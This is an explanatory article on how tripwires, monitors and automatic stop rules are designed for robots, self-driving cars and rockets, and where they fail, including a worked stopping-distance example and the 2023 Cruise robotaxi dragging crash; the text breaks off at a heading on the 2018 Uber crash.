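# Tripwires and heavy supervision for autonomous systems: how monitors and automatic stop rules are designed and where they fail

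## Tripwires, supervision and safety envelopes: the basic terms

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses and carries out its own movements without a person steering it from moment to moment. Examples include self-driving cars, drones, warehouse vehicles and many robot arms. Their software makes mistakes, their sensors get dirty, and people walk in front of them, so engineers add two kinds of protection. A tripwire is an automatic rule that triggers a stop, or some other fallback, when a monitored quantity crosses a set limit. For example, a warehouse vehicle may brake whenever the nearest obstacle is less than 0.95 m away. Heavy supervision means that people with the authority and the means to intervene watch the system closely.

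Both ideas predate the computer. In 1873 Emile Maertens of Philadelphia patented an *Improvement in electrical stop-motions for machinery*, a circuit that let a worker anywhere in a mill cut off the steam. In 1894 Nathan Nash's *Stopping apparatus for engines* did the same job with push buttons, an early form of the emergency stop. The dead man's handle came with electric trains at the end of the 19th century, when drivers began working without a fireman. According to How It Works' *What is the dead man's handle?*, a sprung knob cut the current and applied the brakes as soon as the driver's hand came off it. Unlike a stop button, the handle works even if nobody notices the trouble.

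### Envelope, monitor, tripwire, supervisor

A rule that stops a machine depends on a safety envelope, the set of states in which the machine may operate. A state is a list of numbers such as position, speed, distance from obstacles and contact force. For the small rover in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the envelope can cap the speed and restrict the position or the distance to nearby obstacles.

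*Safe-SDL* (2026), which concerns laboratories where robots run the experiments, expresses the same idea mathematically. A function h assigns a number to every state x. The system is inside the envelope when h(x) is positive, on the edge when it is zero, and outside when it is negative. If there are several limits, each has its own function, and the envelope contains only the states where every function is zero or more, so a robot that keeps the required distance but breaks its speed limit is outside.

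The envelope differs from the operational design domain, which covers the areas, speeds, weather and other conditions for which engineers designed the system. *Safe-SDL* treats the domain as the limits of valid operation and the envelope as the set of states from which the system is guaranteed to keep operating validly. A warehouse robot in a dry, well-lit aisle may be well within its domain. But if it is moving at full speed with a pallet just ahead, it may already be outside its envelope, because braking can no longer preserve the required gap.

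An envelope needs a monitor, the sensors and logic that determine whether the machine has crossed a limit. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2019) gives the example of checking that a robot's speed does not exceed some value v₀ while its arm is unfolded. The paper's definition of a monitor also includes starting the corrective action, which makes the monitor and the tripwire one device. It helps to treat them separately because they fail in different ways. The monitor can get the distance to a wall wrong, or it can get the distance right and the tripwire can still fail to apply the brake.

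Monitors can measure more than distance and speed. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists environment monitors, which look for conditions where a learned system is known to perform badly (bad weather, flying upside down), and health monitors, which track the system's internal state for signs of stress, such as unusual use of computing resources. Behaviour monitors compare inputs and outputs with fixed bounds. According to the paper, a monitor is worth building only if engineers can describe a region that is both safe and useful, in terms easier to verify than the learned system itself, and the machine can detect leaving that region and respond. The need for a response is easy to forget, but even a perfect black ice detector is of little use if the vehicle is already on the ice when it triggers.

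A tripwire usually causes a protective stop, which a safety function triggers automatically, whereas an emergency stop is triggered by a person. Both are meant to bring the machine to a safe state, in which the remaining risk is acceptable, but stopping can itself be dangerous. *Safe-ROS* (2025), whose monitor halts a nuclear inspection robot that gets too close to an obstacle, notes that the robot may halt in a hazardous place. Designers usually put the tripwire inside the edge of the envelope. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes monitors with a buffer inside the true boundary, so that the recovery can finish before the machine reaches it.

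A supervisor may stop a machine when no tripwire has fired, or restart one that has tripped. Restarting is riskier, and the law treats the two powers differently. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, lets the remote supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine only stop it, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. These commands may work only when the supervisor can see the machine and its working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are operational. The control system must perform the safety functions by itself, whatever the supervisor orders, so the supervisor can add to the automatic protection but not override it. The regulation also forbids the machine to operate when its supervisory function is inactive, which makes this rule a tripwire on supervision itself, like the dead man's handle.

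### From hazard to standstill

Several things must happen between the appearance of a hazard and a safe state, and each takes time. Suppose a pallet slides into the path of a warehouse robot. A sensor has to measure it, and if the sensor is a scanner that sweeps the aisle at intervals and has just passed the spot, the measurement must wait for the next sweep. A computer then estimates the distance from the measurement, compares it with the limit, and signals the brakes. The robot begins to slow down only once the brakes take hold.

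The robot keeps moving during all of these steps. *DaVoS* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model for scoring the safety of self-driving vehicles, adds the delays from sensor sampling, computing and queueing, communication, scheduling, control calculation and actuation into a single figure called the sense–decide–act overhead. At constant speed, multiplying the speed by this overhead gives the distance the vehicle travels before its response takes effect. At 30 m/s, the starting speed in the paper's car-following example, the vehicle travels 6 m with an overhead of 0.2 s, 18 m with 0.6 s and 30 m with 1.0 s. An accelerating vehicle travels further, by half the acceleration times the square of the overhead.

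Factory safety rules rest on the same addition, with the roles reversed: the machine stays put and the worker's hand moves. A light curtain is a row of beams in front of a press that stops the press when a hand breaks one of them. It has to stand far enough away that the press stops before the hand arrives. OSHA's *Machine Guarding eTool*, a guide from the US workplace safety regulator, gives two formulas for that distance. The one in the regulation multiplies a hand speed of 63 inches (1.6 m) per second by the stopping time of the press. The fuller one, for meeting an industry standard, reads:

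Ds = K × (Ts + Tc + Tr + Tbm) + Dpf

K is the hand speed, Ts is the machine's stopping time, Tc is the response time of the control system, and Tr is the response time of the light curtain and its interface. Tbm is an allowance for variation in the brakes. Dpf is an added distance that depends on the smallest object the curtain can detect, since a hand may reach some way through the curtain before it breaks a beam.

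The short and full formulas can give very different distances. For a press that stops in 0.20 s, with delays of 0.03 s for the controls, 0.02 s for the curtain and 0.05 s for brake variation (invented but reasonable figures), the short formula puts the curtain 12.6 inches away. The full formula includes the extra 0.10 s and puts it 18.9 inches away, 50% farther, before adding Dpf. Brakes also wear, so OSHA's guide requires a measured stopping time and suggests repeating the measurement periodically.

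The signal link can fail completely as well as slowly. In the arrangement Maertens preferred, current held up a weight that dropped when the circuit broke, so a cut wire stopped the mill. Nash's button worked by closing a circuit, so a cut wire disabled the button and left the engine running, and nothing revealed the fault until someone needed the button.

### A worked example

Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, a review of how to check a robot's actions before it executes them, gives a case small enough to calculate by hand. The stopping distance is

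d = vτ + v²/(2a) + m

where v is the speed, τ the total delay before braking begins, a the braking deceleration and m a safety margin. The first term is the reaction distance, which the robot covers at full speed while the chain of delays runs its course. The second is the braking distance.

The robot moves at 1.2 m/s, has a delay of 0.25 s, brakes at 1.6 m/s² and keeps a margin of 0.2 m:

- reaction distance: 1.2 × 0.25 = 0.30 m
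- braking distance: 1.2² / (2 × 1.6) = 0.45 m
- margin: 0.20 m
- total: 0.95 m

Now something blocks part of the sensor's view, and the clearance the robot can rely on falls to 0.8 m. That is less than the 0.95 m stopping distance, so the tripwire must already have acted. In the envelope's notation, h is the clearance minus the stopping distance, which is −0.15 m here. The reliable clearance is the estimated clearance minus an allowance for uncertainty, so a reading of 1.0 m that could be wrong by 0.2 m counts as 0.8 m.

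If every number is exact, the robot would stop after 0.75 m, with 5 cm to spare. The margin allows for errors in these numbers. If worn brakes deliver 1.4 m/s² instead of 1.6, a loss of one eighth, the reaction and braking distances add up to about 0.81 m and the robot touches the obstacle.

Doubling the delay to 0.5 s raises the total distance needed from 0.95 m to 1.25 m. Doubling the speed to 2.4 m/s raises it to 2.6 m, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Slowing down is therefore often a good alternative to stopping. At 1.0 m/s the same robot needs only 0.76 m, so the clearance of 0.8 m is enough. Or's scheme allows for this, since the check on a proposed action can authorize it, modify it, block it, switch to a fallback or escalate to a person. The formula assumes a stationary obstacle, and someone walking towards the robot reduces the clearance.

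### Four outcomes of a trip decision

A monitor works from estimates, so it can be wrong about whether a hazard is present. The tripwire may act when there is no hazard or fail to act when there is one.

| | Hazard present | Hazard absent |
|---|---|---|
| Tripwire acts | Hit: the robot brakes for a pallet in its path | False alarm: the robot brakes for a reflection on the floor |
| Tripwire stays silent | Miss: the robot drives on towards a pallet outside the sensor's view | Correct silence: the robot drives on down a clear aisle |

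Moving the threshold usually reduces one kind of error and increases the other, so where to set it depends on how much harm each does. The table omits nuisance alarms, which are warnings that are correct by their rule but useless to the person who receives them.

A trip should count as a hit, in the top left cell, only if it leaves the robot enough room to stop. Suppose the tripwire in the example fires when the robot is 0.6 m from the pallet. The robot covers 0.30 m before the brakes take hold and strikes the pallet at about 0.7 m/s, but an incident log would show that the tripwire worked.

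The bottom row is harder to study than the top one. Stops leave records, but no stop occurs in either a miss or a correct silence, so the two look alike until there is a collision or a near miss. A log of stops can therefore be used to count false alarms but not missed hazards.

Or's "silent failure" is similar to a miss but somewhat broader. It covers any case in which the system authorizes an action that the true situation rules out, or acts on evidence too poor to justify the action, even if the action turns out to be safe. In Or's example, an out-of-date map shows free space where a pallet now stands. The planning software proposes a shortcut, the instruction passes a check because "move to the target pallet" is harmless, and the low-level controller accepts the speed because it relies on the same map. If the pallet had been elsewhere, the table would record a correct silence, but Or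 would still record a failure. That seems the better rule for engineers, who want to find the outdated map before it causes harm.

### Three ways to put a person in charge

"Human supervision" covers jobs that have little in common. The most useful way to distinguish them is by what the machine does while the person is thinking.

A person in the loop must approve each action. *Principles into Practice*, which deals with military AI, gives the example of a pilot who uses an AI system to identify a target and then explicitly authorizes each stage of the engagement. The system waits for each approval, so it goes no further while the person decides, but it can act only as quickly as the person approves.

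A person on the loop watches the system and can veto its actions. *Trusted Autonomy* (2017) describes a robot that evaluates, decides and begins to act, with a supervisor who can stop it when necessary. The supervisor's reaction time then adds to the delay before the robot stops. If the warehouse robot had no tripwire and its supervisor took one second to notice the pallet and press a button, the reaction distance alone would be 1.2 m, four times the automatic figure, not counting the delay in the brakes. The supervisor also has to be paying attention. A 2012 Human Rights Watch report on autonomous weapons counted weapons with a person on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was too limited to make a practical difference. It is fair to apply the same test to a car or a forklift.

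In the remaining role, a person helps only on request. The machine detects that it is stuck, stops or holds back, and asks. Plus One Robotics' *Our Bet on Human-in-the-Loop Automation* describes remote staff who answer warehouse picking robots within 2 to 5 seconds. (Despite the "in the loop" of the title, staff do not approve every pick.) According to the company's figures, which come from 60 robots at five customers, people intervened in 3.8 million of 250 million picks, or about one in 66. Each intervention stopped the robot for 5 to 10 seconds. Such a pause is harmless for an arm holding a parcel, but a vehicle that kept moving at 1.2 m/s while it waited 5 seconds for an answer would travel 6 m.

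Supervision can be heavy when a person approves the machine's actions or watches it operate, but not when the person only answers its requests. In that role the person sees only the cases the machine flags, and a monitor that misses a hazard sends no request. The European definition of a supervisory function, "remote non permanent surveillance" with alerts and limited orders, is closer to this lighter role, which helps explain why the regulation requires the machine to perform its safety functions without the supervisor.

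## What stopping achieves, and when a stop is dangerous

A safe state must have an acceptable remaining risk, and the machine must be able to reach it from where it is and stay in it without further action. A warehouse robot reaches a safe state if it halts 20 cm short of a pallet, but not if it halts with a wheel on someone's foot.

Judging whether a risk is acceptable requires a baseline. For driverless vehicles, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) uses human driving. It defines a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. A footnote gives an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death per ten million hours. That figure is an average over all driving, so it cannot show whether a particular bend in the road is a good place to stop.

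A stop carries risk while the machine slows down and again while it stands still, and the risk of standing grows with the wait. Let R_s be the risk during the stopping manoeuvre, r the risk per minute at standstill, and T the number of minutes until someone moves the machine or restarts it. Stopping here is the better choice when

R_s + r × T < R_c

where R_c is the total risk of carrying on to a better place. A rule of "when in doubt, stop" assumes that r is close to zero. In a fenced factory cell it usually is, and most of the engineering of stops grew up in factories.

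### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, described here from a close paraphrase by Schneider Electric, a maker of industrial controls. A category 0 stop removes power from the motors immediately, so the machine comes to rest without motor control. A category 1 stop keeps the motors powered until they have brought the machine to rest, then removes the power. A category 2 stop also uses the motors to bring the machine to rest but leaves the power on.

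A robot arm may be swinging a heavy casting from one bench to another when a stop is triggered. In a category 0 stop, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, each joint brakes as fast as it can and the arm may leave its programmed path. Momentum keeps the joints turning after the motors lose power, so the brakes have to act at the moment power is lost, according to Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Subfunction*. Even a short delay matters with a heavy load, since an unsupported object falls 5 cm in 0.1 s and 20 cm in 0.2 s. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* includes a warning to keep out of the machine's working zone while it coasts down.

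A category 1 stop suits the loaded arm better in most emergencies. The arm slows along its planned path, where the programmer has presumably left room for it, and the brakes then hold the casting without power. But this requires working motors and a working controller, so if the controller has failed, the controlled stop may never happen. Universal Robots therefore uses category 1 for the emergency stop and category 0 for detected faults and exceeded safety limits.

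A category 2 stop is convenient for short interruptions because the motors hold the casting in place and work resumes as soon as the person in the cell has left. But the arm stays powered while someone stands next to it, so it needs a further tripwire. Rainbow Robotics' *Stop Category* describes one that starts a category 0 stop if the arm's position changes.

The stop category does not specify what happens to the gripper. If a suction gripper draws its power from the same supply as the arm, a category 1 stop halts the arm smoothly, then cuts the power, and the gripper drops the casting. Designers therefore have to keep the suction supplied or use a gripper that a spring holds shut. No stop category frees a trapped person either, so if the arm has pinned someone's hand against the bench, the hand stays pinned once the brakes lock.

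Protective stops and emergency stops differ in what triggers them, and the stop category is chosen separately. Controllers from the robot maker ABB have dedicated inputs for each. ABB's *Protective stop and emergency stop* explains that the protective inputs can take their signal from devices that detect a person's presence. According to ABB's *Robot stopping functions*, the installer can select category 0 or 1 for either kind of stop. A protective stop may happen many times in a shift, so an easy restart is important. Someone who hits the emergency button has usually seen something that the automatic rules missed, so removing the power is the cautious choice. The term "protective stop" can mislead, because Universal Robots uses it both for a category 2 stop, which leaves the power on, and for the category 0 stop that follows a fault. A worker about to reach in and free a jammed part needs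 to know which of these has happened.

### Machines that fall when the power goes

All of this assumes a machine that stays up by itself. Robots that balance on legs do not, and neither do drones, which have to land, hover or fly home when they cannot continue.

Factory safety systems typically brake a robot's joints abruptly. This turns a humanoid into a standing pendulum that topples, according to RPTU's *AI-SafeHumanRobot*, which describes a German university project looking for an alternative. A rough calculation can treat a 1.7 m tall robot with locked joints as a uniform rod pivoting at the feet. If the robot is leaning by 5° when the joints lock, it reaches the floor about 1.2 s later. Its head lands at roughly √(3gL), where g is the acceleration of gravity and L the height, or 7 m/s (25 km/h). It could hit anyone within 1.7 m on that side. These numbers make it easy to believe the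 warning in Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, an article by an industry supplier, that a category 0 stop on a walking humanoid may do more harm than the hazard that prompted it.

Stopping is less of a problem for four-legged robots. The emergency button on the one in Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* puts all joints into high damping. The joints stop accepting commands but resist outside forces, so the body should sink rather than drop. The manual's guidance is to assume a stopping distance of up to about 1 m on flat ground and more on slopes.

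A humanoid could also stand still and keep balancing, which resembles a category 2 stop, or kneel down and then cut its power, which resembles category 1. Both need a working balance controller, working legs and a charged battery. If one of these has failed, the robot may be unable to reach a safe state, and the only protection left is to keep people out of its falling range. Keeping people away conflicts with the purpose of a humanoid, whose value lies in touching things. Mobile warehouse robots, by contrast, stay safe by avoiding contact, as the robotics executive Melonee Wise points out in Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*.

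Existing standards offer little help. The engineers' association IEEE (2025) found that most robot standards assume machines that are fixed in place or stable at rest. According to a proposal for a new standard submitted to ISO, the international standards body, the rules for driverless industrial trucks exclude self-balancing robots, the rules for industrial robots omit the risks of moving around, and the rules for service robots do not apply in industry.

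The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. Consultation on the working draft closed on 21 June 2025, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *ISO/WD 25785-1* (2025). Novanta, a company with a seat in the working group, published *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, which dates the start of development to July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline. That points to completion in mid-2028. By June 2026 ISO had begun consulting its committee on a first full draft. The standard will apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it will not cover humanoids in homes or shops.

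### The minimal risk condition

A car stays upright without power, but stopping it can still be dangerous because it shares the road with other traffic. For cars, the counterpart to the safe state is the minimal risk condition. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation* (2021), known as J3016, defines this as a stable, stopped condition to which a user or the automated system may bring the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The European rules define it almost identically.

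Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that J3016's definition of a "minimal risk condition" does not require risk to be minimal in any objective sense, and that safety is explicitly outside the standard's scope. The car only has to be stopped and the risk lower, presumably than if it had kept driving. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) also found the term ambiguous, and interpreted it as where a vehicle stops and what it does while stopped. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues for hierarchies of such conditions to suit different failures. That is sensible, since a car with one dead camera can probably reach the next exit, while a car with failing brakes should not try.

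The United Nations has chosen a more modest name. On 24 June 2026 its vehicle-rules forum adopted a regulation on automated driving systems, which GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, lists as UN Regulation No. 185. A drafting change of May 2026, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one of its tables with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The rules take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). (Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) expected them within about a month of 8 July, but governments normally have some six months to object to a new UN vehicle regulation, so January is more plausible.)

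The UN requirements specify when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how or where. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance under which the vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. The examples range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking spot. European law is stricter. The car must stop in the "safest possible place", given the traffic and the road, and should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s².

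### On the tracks, in the fast lane, in front of a fire engine

Suppose a car 5 m long is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) towards a railway crossing that takes up 10 m of road. A fault triggers a stop at 4 m/s², which takes 24 m. If the front bumper is between 24 m and 9 m short of the crossing when the fault occurs, part of the car will stop on the tracks. The car covers that stretch in about one second, so the case is rare, but it is very dangerous because a train may be unable to stop. Braking at 8 m/s² would stop the car in 12 m and keep it off the tracks in most of these cases. In the rest, braking slightly more gently than 4 m/s² would carry it across. The tripwire can set the right braking rate only if it has the position of the crossing, and the fault may be in the map or the positioning system.

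A car that stops on a freeway risks being hit from behind. From 30 m/s, a stop at 4 m/s² takes 7.5 s and 112 m. A following driver who takes 1.5 s to react and then brakes at 5 m/s² needs 135 m to avoid a stationary car, but a truck or a bend may hide the car until the driver is closer than that. Suppose, using invented figures, that a car stopped in a live lane has a 1 in 1,000 chance per minute of being hit, and help takes ten minutes to arrive. Driving the impaired car to the next exit takes one minute and carries a 1 in 500 chance of a crash. Stopping is half as dangerous per minute, but its total risk is about 1%, compared with 0.2% for driving to the exit. With badly damaged sensors, the comparison could easily reverse. iTeh Standards' *ISO 23793-1:2024* (2024) distinguishes a straight stop, a stop that follows the lane and a stop on the shoulder. Stopping in a safer place generally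 demands more from the equipment that still works.

A car that stops in front of a fire engine may be in no danger itself, but it creates a risk for whoever is waiting for the engine. A definition that counts only crashes leaves that person out. The British standards body BSI uses a broader definition in *Minimal risk condition* (2023), which covers a collision "or other loss". San Francisco had repeated trouble with robotaxis that obstructed emergency crews, and with groups of them that stopped in traffic.

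The European rules partly address this problem. After the stop, an on-board or remote operator may request that the car move at up to 6 km/h to a better place nearby. At that speed it travels 20 m in 12 s. But another clause lets the car leave its minimal risk condition only after a person or a self-check confirms that the cause of the stop is gone. The two provisions are hard to reconcile if the cause is a broken sensor.

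Stops in unsafe places may also go unreported. In April 2026 SAE, the body behind J3016, commented on this gap in the draft UN text in a note listed as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The draft requires manufacturers to report when a vehicle fails to reach the mitigated risk condition, but not when it reaches that condition in an unsafe place, a term the draft does not define. A vehicle that stops on a railway line could therefore be counted as having stopped successfully.

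### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

The best-documented case of a harmful safety manoeuvre involves a robotaxi that had already stopped. At 9:29 pm in San Francisco, an empty driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, pulled away from a traffic light beside a human-driven Nissan. A pedestrian was crossing the far side of the junction against the signal. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, reconstructed the sequence from two reports that Cruise had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

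| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk. The robotaxi is moving at about 5.5 mph and accelerating. |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane. Its speed is now about 13.5 mph. |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane, blocked by oncoming traffic. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph. |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi's software loses track of her and afterwards detects her only intermittently. |
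| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 m) ahead. |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi commands braking and steering at 19.1 mph. |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h). |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi comes to rest with the pedestrian underneath. |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her. |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because her body resists the movement. |
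| Within 5 | Remote staff in Arizona connect. The car is already pulling over. |
| 5.8 | The wheel slip puts the car into a degraded mode, and it begins to slow. |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, about 20 feet (6 m) from where it first came to rest. |

Cruise's account, published in January 2024 with the two reports, begins with the Nissan's driver, who hit the pedestrian, threw her into the robotaxi's path and fled. Cruise wrote that the robotaxi then "unavoidably struck her". Koopman disputes "unavoidably". According to Exponent's analysis, braking at −0.78 s would have avoided contact. The stopping formula makes this credible. At 18.4 mph (8.2 m/s), with a brake delay of 0.2 s, stopping within 6.6 m takes about 7 m/s², which is hard braking but possible on a dry road. The car issued its brake command about half a second after the −0.78 s mark. It had also accelerated towards the crosswalk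 while she was in its lane, because the software predicted that she would be out of the lane in time.

After a collision, the software chose the car's response by classifying who was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. In some cases the car would stay put, and in many others it would pull out of traffic. Here the collision detection system registered a side impact, so the car pulled over. The pedestrian was so close to the front that the car's body hid much of her from the lidar, its laser scanner. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them. A map error also contributed, because the software did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane.

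The pullover began 0.05 s after the car came to rest, so nobody could have prevented it. The remote staff connected quickly, within five seconds of the impact, and could see that the car had thrown a pedestrian onto its hood and hear the bumps. By then the car had been dragging the pedestrian for up to three seconds, and the video link had a slight delay. If the car had stood still for even ten seconds, the staff would very probably have known enough to keep it there.

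The car stopped when its wheel-slip rule fired. That rule monitors whether the car can still move accurately, and it fired because the pedestrian's body was holding the wheel back. Without it, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. The rule worked as intended, but it was meant to detect a different problem, so it was luck that it helped her.

Koopman's main criticism is that the car should not have moved by itself after the collision. It had just hit something that its own software treated as possibly a person, and situations after a collision vary too much for an automatic manoeuvre. Koopman argues that the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone under the car, must be clear before the car moves, and that it should wait briefly for remote staff even if it blocks the lane. Koopman suggests that public anger over stranded robotaxis may have led the designers to make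 the car move instead. If so, a measure meant to prevent harmful stops contributed to a worse injury. Koopman also thinks that Cruise removed its on-board safety drivers too early, since a driver would have felt the impact and could have stopped the car from moving off.

The European rules may not have prevented the dragging. Under them, a system that has crashed must aim to stop and then aim for a minimal risk manoeuvre, and a pullover could count as one. The car cannot return to normal operation until its self-checks or an operator confirm that it is in a safe operational state. Exponent found no hardware or software failure in the robotaxi, so it might well have passed a self-check.

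Cruise's handling of the crash damaged the company as much as the crash itself did. More than 100 employees knew of the dragging before Cruise met officials on 3 October, but in the meetings Cruise only played, or tried to play, a video and did not mention the dragging aloud. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise intended to deceive officials, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

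Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), dated 2 November, covers the collision detection software on 950 vehicles (US road safety regulator's recall number 23E-086). Cruise fixed the fault with a software update and said that the updated car would have remained stationary on 2 October. The update changes what the car does after a collision but does not address the late braking before it. Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If all 950 cars drove 100 miles a day, that would mean between one case in three years and three or four cases a year. Ordinary test driving would not reveal a fault this rare, but it is still too frequent to ignore.

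NHTSA closed its investigation of Cruise in January 2025. The agency's *ODI Resume* (2025) cites as reasons the recall and the fact that Cruise had ceased operations, with none of its driving software still running on public roads.

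## Where to set the trip point: false alarms against missed hazards

Unneeded stops can do harm too, so engineers have to weigh false alarms against missed hazards when they choose a tripwire's trip point, the value at which it fires. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar in the 1940s and 1950s, gives them a way to do this.

### Two overlapping curves

Suppose a warehouse robot's monitor converts each sensor reading into a hazard score. Sensors are noisy, so the same aisle gives a slightly different score each time. Scores from empty aisles might form a bell-shaped curve centred on 0, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. Scores from aisles blocked by a pallet might form a curve of the same width centred on 3. The curves overlap, and an empty aisle is as likely as a blocked one to produce a score of 1.5.

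The tripwire fires when the score exceeds a threshold. The hit rate is the share of the area under the blocked-aisle bell curve that lies above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the same share for the empty-aisle curve.

| Threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 1.5 | 93.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 2.0 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 3.0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.1% |

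The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. It runs from a tripwire that never fires, where both rates are 0%, to one that always fires, where both are 100%. Changing the threshold only moves the tripwire along this curve. Getting more hits without more false alarms takes a better monitor, one that moves the two bell curves further apart. The distance between their centres in standard deviations is called d′ ("d-prime"), and it is 3 here. A monitor with 99% hits and 1% false alarms needs a d′ of about 4.65.

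To find the best point on the curve, let p be the probability of a hazard, given the score. Firing is the better choice when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

where C_miss is the harm done by a miss and C_false the harm done by an unneeded stop. If a miss does 1,000 times as much harm, the tripwire should fire whenever p exceeds about 1 in 1,000. That is a reasonable setting for a fenced factory cell, but on a freeway the ratio is smaller.

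### Why most trips can be false

When hazards are rare, most of a tripwire's trips can be false alarms even if its monitor is accurate. Suppose a monitor detects 99% of hazards and gives a false alarm in 1% of safe checks, and a hazard is present in 1 of every 10,000 checks. In a million checks, the tripwire fires for 99 of the 100 hazards and in 9,999 of the 999,900 safe checks. Only 99 of the 10,098 trips, or about 1%, are for real hazards.

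Raising the threshold increases the share of trips that are real, but the tripwire also misses more hazards. For half the trips to be real, the false-alarm rate has to fall to about 1 in 12,000. If the same monitor's scores follow a bell curve, the hit rate then drops to about 81%, so the tripwire misses about 19 hazards in 100 instead of one.

The more often a monitor checks, the lower its false-alarm rate per check also has to be. A scanner that checks the aisle ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per check would mean 360 false trips an hour. To limit false trips to one in 1,000 hours, the rate would have to be 1 in 36 million. Errors tend to come in runs, so there would be fewer separate trips than these figures suggest, but few machines could work with a tripwire that fired on every bad reading.

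### Waiting, warning and voting

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to wait for confirmation. If errors are independent and the tripwire fires only after two bad readings in a row, a false-alarm rate of 1% falls to 1 in 10,000. With three readings it falls to one in a million. The hit rate drops only from 99% to 98% with two readings and 97% with three. The larger drawback is delay. At ten readings a second, each extra reading takes 0.1 s, in which the warehouse robot at 1.2 m/s covers 12 cm and a car at 30 m/s covers 3 m. Waiting also does little against an error that persists, such as a steady reflection from a wet floor.

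Another remedy is to warn first and stop later. A false chime or gentle slowdown does little harm, so its threshold can be lower than the one for a full stop. But the lower threshold produces more false alarms, which can teach people to ignore the warning. A warning also needs someone who can act on it in time. A driver who takes 1.5 s to react at 30 m/s travels 45 m before touching the brake, so a useful warning must come early, when there is less evidence of a hazard.

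Voting between sensors avoids most of the delay. Suppose each sensor has a small miss rate m and a small false-alarm rate f, and the sensors' errors are independent.

| Rule for firing | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Misses and false alarms if m = f = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | m | f | 1% and 1% |
| Either of two sensors | m² | about 2f | 0.01% and 2% |
| Both of two sensors | about 2m | f² | 2% and 0.01% |
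| Any two of three sensors | about 3m² | about 3f² | 0.03% and 0.03% |

The 3 in the last row comes from the three possible pairs of sensors, any of which can be wrong together. Two-of-three voting is the only rule in the table that reduces both errors. In the base-rate example, it raises the share of trips that are real from 1% to about 25%. That is a large gain for two extra sensors, though most trips are still false.

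Crewed rockets show the same trade-off at much lower failure rates. When flight computers detect an emergency, they can cut off the engines and carry the crew capsule away from the rocket. A missed emergency can kill the crew, while a false alarm wastes the mission. In *Knowing When to Stop*, a NASA training presentation, Fussell and Rahaman (2018) compared sensor arrangements using invented but realistic failure rates. Their basic sensor is more likely to fail low, which hides an emergency, than to fail high, which triggers a false abort.

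| Arrangement | Fails to abort | Aborts falsely | Either, including software faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 120,000 | 1 in 670,000 | 1 in 91,000 |
| Two sensors, either can trigger | 1 in 1,700,000 | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 210,000 |
| Three of four must agree | 1 in 980,000 | 1 in 5,600,000 | 1 in 310,000 |
| Added sensor of a different kind | under 1 in a billion | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 190,000 |

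The second sensor doubles the rate of false aborts, as the formula predicts. It reduces missed aborts much less than the formula predicts, because one event can disable both sensors. If the sensors failed completely independently, the rate of missed aborts would be about 1 in 14 billion, not 1 in 1.7 million. Voting also needs more complicated software, which introduces its own faults.

Fussell and Rahaman conclude that voting is the most reliable option, although cost, weight and schedule often force a compromise. Their totals count both kinds of failure equally, but a sensor that has failed low does harm only on a flight that needs an abort, while one that has failed high can spoil any flight. Because a missed abort can kill people, a designer could reasonably prefer the sensor of a different kind despite its worse total.

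### The Uber crash in Tempe, March 2018

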